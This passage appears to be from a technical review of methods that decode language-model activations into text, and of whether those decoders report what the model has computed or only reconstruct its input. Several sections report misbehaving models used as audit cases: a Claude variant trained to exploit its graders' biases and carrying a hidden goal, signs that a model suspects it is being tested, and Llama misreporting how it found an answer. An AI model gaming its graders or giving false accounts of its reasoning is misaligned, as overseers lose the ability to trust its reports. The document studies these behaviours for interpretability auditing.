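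Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this possibility input inversion. Their decoder's descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the text, but most of their content is not quotation. A description cannot copy the whole text, because it has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. They suggest that within this limit, reporting the model's internal processing may be more useful than quoting, but warn that stronger optimization could still lead to inversion.

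The length limit keeps the decoder from transcribing the input but still lets it write a good summary. Descriptions modelled on Claude's summaries already reach a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, and the later gain could come from better summaries, from computed results or from both. To find out which, researchers could give a reconstructor the last 500 tokens of the original text and compare the resulting FVE with the FVE from the decoder's descriptions.

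The five tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use to track progress don't settle the question either because, as they note, a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five. Scores rose during training, but some gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% on classification questions for Claude Opus 4.6.

#### False claims about the context

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text. For example, the description of a passage about a historical dynasty may include a false claim that the text names a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the rate of false claims as substantial and roughly flat throughout training, even as the FVE rises.

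In a study of these errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compared them with the input text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details, and most false claims were still related to the subject. The Rep2Text reconstruction about the Academy Awards had similar errors.

In a test that deleted one claim at a time, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an irrelevant one. A plausible explanation is that a related error still carries useful information, as when the wrong king's name helps the reconstructor identify the right dynasty. If so, the reward does little to discourage such errors and may even favour keeping them.

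These differences were too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true, but a decoder could make the same mistake at every token. All these measurements concern claims about the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that they do not establish how often claims about the model's thinking are false.

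#### Descriptions that go beyond the text

Some of the findings are hard to explain as restatements of the input. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions referred to the language of the coming reply well before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian case, these references began before the prompt's only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". The researchers later found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

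The English text gave an ordinary reader little reason to expect Russian. However, Anthropic usually starts these decoders from earlier versions of its Claude models. If the starting version had also learned to associate such text with Russian, the decoder could have recovered the prompt and then made that association itself.

This problem is clearer in an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the models that grade its answers. The variant had learned about these biases from invented documents about an Oxford study. The decoder's training passages did not include those documents, yet some of its descriptions named the study, even for general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" The name cannot have come from the prompt, but the decoder began as a copy of the altered model, so it could have named the study from its own weights.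 Giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how often it mentions the study anyway.

In the Taboo result, the decoders described different secret words for identical text. This is better evidence because they had not learned the secrets.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. For each conversation, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the reply and checked whether any mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of conversations had such a description, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. But the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, which a decoder could do by recovering the question and recognizing it. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, but it also changed the text that a decoder could recover.

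Steering is more informative. Adding a vector for being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting the vector lowered the rate. The prompts stayed the same, although the replies could change. As with the pirate vector, the decoder may have detected the added vector rather than a belief the model had formed on its own.

Editing the descriptions can also change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half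 the time. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into vectors that affect the model's plan. It is weaker evidence that the decoder read the plan, because a reader could also guess "rabbit" from the carrot and the need to rhyme with "grab it".

In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the autoencoder's decoder on the LatentQA dataset to answer questions. Decoders first trained to write out preceding text, rather than as part of an autoencoder, were often about as good and took less compute to train. After two or three million preceding-text examples, though, they tried to reproduce the preceding text on one test instead of answering the question.

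### Labels from experiments on the target model

A label can also record the result of an experiment. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the decoder learns to predict the results of applying existing interpretability methods to the target. The study covers three kinds of question, and the input text helps answer some far more than others.

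#### Descriptions of features

In the first kind, the decoder describes what a direction in the target model's activations represents. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large dictionary of directions called features. For each feature, an automated procedure collects passages where the feature is strongly active, and a language model describes what the passages have in common. A feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might get the label "city names".

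The decoder receives the feature's direction, which does not come from any one passage, so there is no input text to reconstruct. A language model still generates the label from text, but the target model's activations determine which passages it is given.

Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own held-out features scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the labels. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 58 or 59, so the decoder had learned to do more than look up the nearest label. Qwen3-8B scored 70 on the same features. Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, both close relatives of the target model, scored 77, so the advantage over Qwen3-8B extends to models whose activations are similar to the target's.

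The labels are noisy. When Li, Guo and colleagues examined 100 descriptions with the lowest possible score, they attributed over 40% of the failures to faulty or ambiguous labels and 27% to clear decoder errors.

#### Predicting the effect of an edit

The second kind of label comes from activation patching. The target model processes a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers. The researchers replace its activations at one token, across a block of layers, with the corresponding activations from "Rome is the capital of". The label records whether the most likely next word changes and, if so, what it becomes. In this example, it might be that the output would change to "Italy".

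The prompt does not contain this label, because the label depends on whether the edited token and layers matter to the target. The decoder receives the prompt, the location of the edit and the inserted activation. Li, Guo and colleagues trained another version without the activation to find out which of these inputs the decoder uses.

| Target model | Decoder | Activation provided? | Exactly correct |
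|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yes | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | No | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | No | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yes | 41.7% |

For both targets, the decoder kept about 93% of its accuracy without the activation and still did better than a different model that had it. Most of the decoder's advantage on this task therefore seems to come from sharing the target's weights, which help it predict how the target will respond, rather than from reading the activation.

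Even the four percentage points that the activation adds for Qwen could arise without the activation containing a computed result. The inserted vector comes from a different prompt, so a decoder could recover the word "Rome" from it and answer "Italy" on that basis.

#### Predicting the effect of a hint

The third kind of label comes from running the target on a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "Hint: The answer is B". The decoder must predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. In this task, the decoder receives only the text and no activations.

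After training, Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself were exactly right 83.4% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same labels, was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. Before training, Qwen was right about itself 8.9% of the time and predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although about half the cases in the dataset were changes.

This is direct evidence that a trained copy of the target can predict the target's behaviour from text. Qwen has nearly the same weights as the target, so it can predict how it would answer the question without the hint. Behavioural labels are therefore hard for an unrelated model to predict but much easier for a copy, and most decoders start as copies.

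### Predictive concept decoders

Huang and colleagues wanted a decoder that would predict the target's behaviour and make its evidence visible. Their predictive concept decoder passes the activations through a narrow bottleneck. For each token, an encoder scores 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 with the highest scores. The language model then receives these concepts and the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular question.

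The bottleneck doesn't by itself prevent the decoder from reconstructing the input. The choice of 16 concepts from 32,768 can carry about 196 bits per token, even without the concepts' strengths, while identifying one token in Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes only 17 bits. The bottleneck does provide a short list of concepts that someone can inspect.

#### Web text and filtered beliefs

Despite the stated aim, the main training labels are text written by web page authors, not the target's behaviour. Huang and colleagues split web passages into three segments of 16 tokens. The target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes the first two, and the decoder predicts the third from the activations of the second. They also tried training the decoder to match the probabilities Llama assigned to the next words, which are a measurement of its behaviour. The results were similar but slightly worse,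 and the concepts' interpretability stopped improving earlier in training.

Choi and colleagues used the target model's behaviour to filter the conversations in SynthSys, their dataset about what a model assumes about its user. Each conversation points to an attribute, such as being married. The target model answered several questions that depend on the attribute, and they kept the conversation only if the answers were consistent with it. Fine-tuning on SynthSys teaches the decoder to name the attribute from the activations of the user's message.

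This filter removes labels for beliefs that the target doesn't act on, which LatentQA's labeling method can't do. But it also removes the cases that would best show whether the decoder is reading the target or the text. If the system message describes the user as a woman and the target behaves as if the user were a man, the filter drops the conversation. In one published example that passed the filter, the system message contains "user = woman" and the label is "female". The decoder doesn't receive the system message's activations, but attention can carry this information into the activations of the user's message.

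#### Results on hidden behaviour

In one test, Huang and colleagues disguised requests for dangerous instructions, for example as part of a story about a dream, and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. On the dream prompts, the decoder mentioned the dangerous action 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method, including asking Llama. However, the decoder receives activations from the prompt, which states the action in words such as "how to build a bomb", so it can pass the test by recovering those words.

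Another test had Llama find a prime number, such as the 9,973rd, with the answer given in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to describe a clever calculation it had made up. The decoders usually revealed the hint, and one replied that the answer was "given in the question". This would be useful to an auditor, but the hint is again in the text, so the decoders may have detected only its presence. A control in which the target model doesn't use the hint would test whether they can also detect its use.

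The most convincing test used 58 concepts, such as oceans and denim. The researchers made a vector for each concept by taking the activations for a paragraph about it and subtracting those for an unrelated paragraph. They added each vector to the target's activations for the message "Hi." and asked whether the assistant was thinking about anything specific. The predictive concept decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than Llama itself or an otherwise similar decoder without the bottleneck.

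The message was the same every time, so its text couldn't identify the concept. The test also covered far more concepts than the pirate demonstration. But each vector came from a text about the concept, so a decoder that had learned to recover a text's subject from activations could succeed without reading anything the target had inferred.

#### Checking answers against the concepts

The concept list lets researchers see what the decoder may have based a surprising answer on. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety. The decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time when asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal or formal contexts.

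That description also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have been active for reasons unrelated to liability. The decoder answers from these concepts, so the match helps explain the decoder's answer but does not show why Llama refused. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the reason directly.

The evidence was stronger in a case where Llama claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects this error. That intervention shows that dates matter to Llama's mistake, which a reader could not establish just by noticing that 9.11 looks like a date.

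### Reconstructing the text openly

The stated goal of AVPO, a method Zhao and colleagues introduced in September 2026, is to reconstruct the input. An inverter produces the reconstruction, and a model answers questions from it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had used a similar setup to test other decoders, whereas AVPO uses it as a tool for answering questions.

The inverter first learns to predict the original text token by token, which treats an unimportant word the same as a name. To give more weight to useful content, Zhao and colleagues then score whole reconstructions with

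R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

G measures whether the reconstruction supports the right answer to a question about the gist, and D does the same for a question about a detail. A is an F1 score for names and numbers. Suppose the original contains four names and numbers, and the reconstruction contains three, two of them correct. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1/2, so A = 0.57. If the reconstruction also supports the right answer to the gist question but not to the detail question, R = 0.35 + 0 + 0.17 = 0.52.

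For each activation, the inverter writes eight reconstructions. Direct preference optimization then trains it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring reconstructions, and the process repeats for several rounds. On questions about Llama's activations, the Qwen3-4B inverter's score rose from 0.39 to 0.47 after one round and later reached 0.62. On activations from Mistral-Small, its score rose from 0.41 to 0.64.

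Most of the improvement came from training on the comparison between good and bad reconstructions. In a separate test with one round of training, this raised the gist score from 0.25 to 0.33, while training the inverter only on the preferred reconstructions left the score at about 0.26.

Bauer and colleagues found this kind of training unstable, but they lacked a reliable judge. Zhao and colleagues can check each reconstruction against the original text, which probably makes judging much easier.

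#### What this gains and gives up

An auditor who has the original text can compare it with the reconstruction and catch an invented date before it affects an answer. If the reconstruction is right but the answer is wrong, the error came from the answering model. Decoders that answer directly combine both steps, so their errors are harder to trace. The inverter also never receives the question, so the question can't prompt it to invent a matching detail.

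The reconstructions conveyed the general meaning of unfamiliar text well. On 250 harmful requests, AVPO identified the intent 77% of the time, compared with 54 to 66% for the other trained decoders. It was less reliable on specifics. On the patient-note summaries, preference training lowered its accuracy on the patient's age from 49% to 27% and on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%. The answering model also got the patient's sex right 70% of the time when given no text.

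Preference training also made the output repetitive. For the Qwen3-4B inverter on Llama's activations, the share of reconstructions in which repeated phrases made up at least half the text rose from 1.5% to 36.6%, and the average length rose from 29 to 48 words.

The larger problem is that AVPO's training doesn't reward information that is missing from the original text. Suppose the target model has learned that Gravos Brixuna plays Zephyrball and retrieves this when it processes his name. An inverter that wrote "Zephyrball" would lose points for an unmatched name, even if the activation clearly represented the sport. The method therefore discourages the reports that would be most useful to someone who already has the prompt.

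### What each training target rules out

| Training target | What supplies it | What it rules out | Could someone with the text still guess it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries at the start of autoencoder training | Claude, from the text | Nothing that LatentQA's labels allow | Yes |
| Rebuilding the activation | The target's activation | Rewards for claims that don't help to rebuild it | Largely, because a copy of the target can recompute the activation from the text |
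| The next words of a web page | The page's author | Success by copying only the words in the window | Partly, by continuing the passage |
| Beliefs about the user, filtered by behaviour | The conversation, checked against the target's answers | Labels for beliefs the target doesn't act on | Usually, if they can see the whole conversation |
| Descriptions of features | A language model, from passages that activate the feature | Reconstruction of a particular input, since there is none | There is no input text to read |
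| The effect of patching an activation | The target's output after the edit | Answers copied from the prompt | Often; a trained copy of Qwen was right 59.9% of the time without the activation and 64.0% with it |
| The effect of removing a hint | The target's output without the hint | Answers copied from the prompt | Yes, for a trained copy of Qwen, which was right 83.4% of the time |
| The original text, as in AVPO | The text itself | Details invented to suit the question | Yes, by design |
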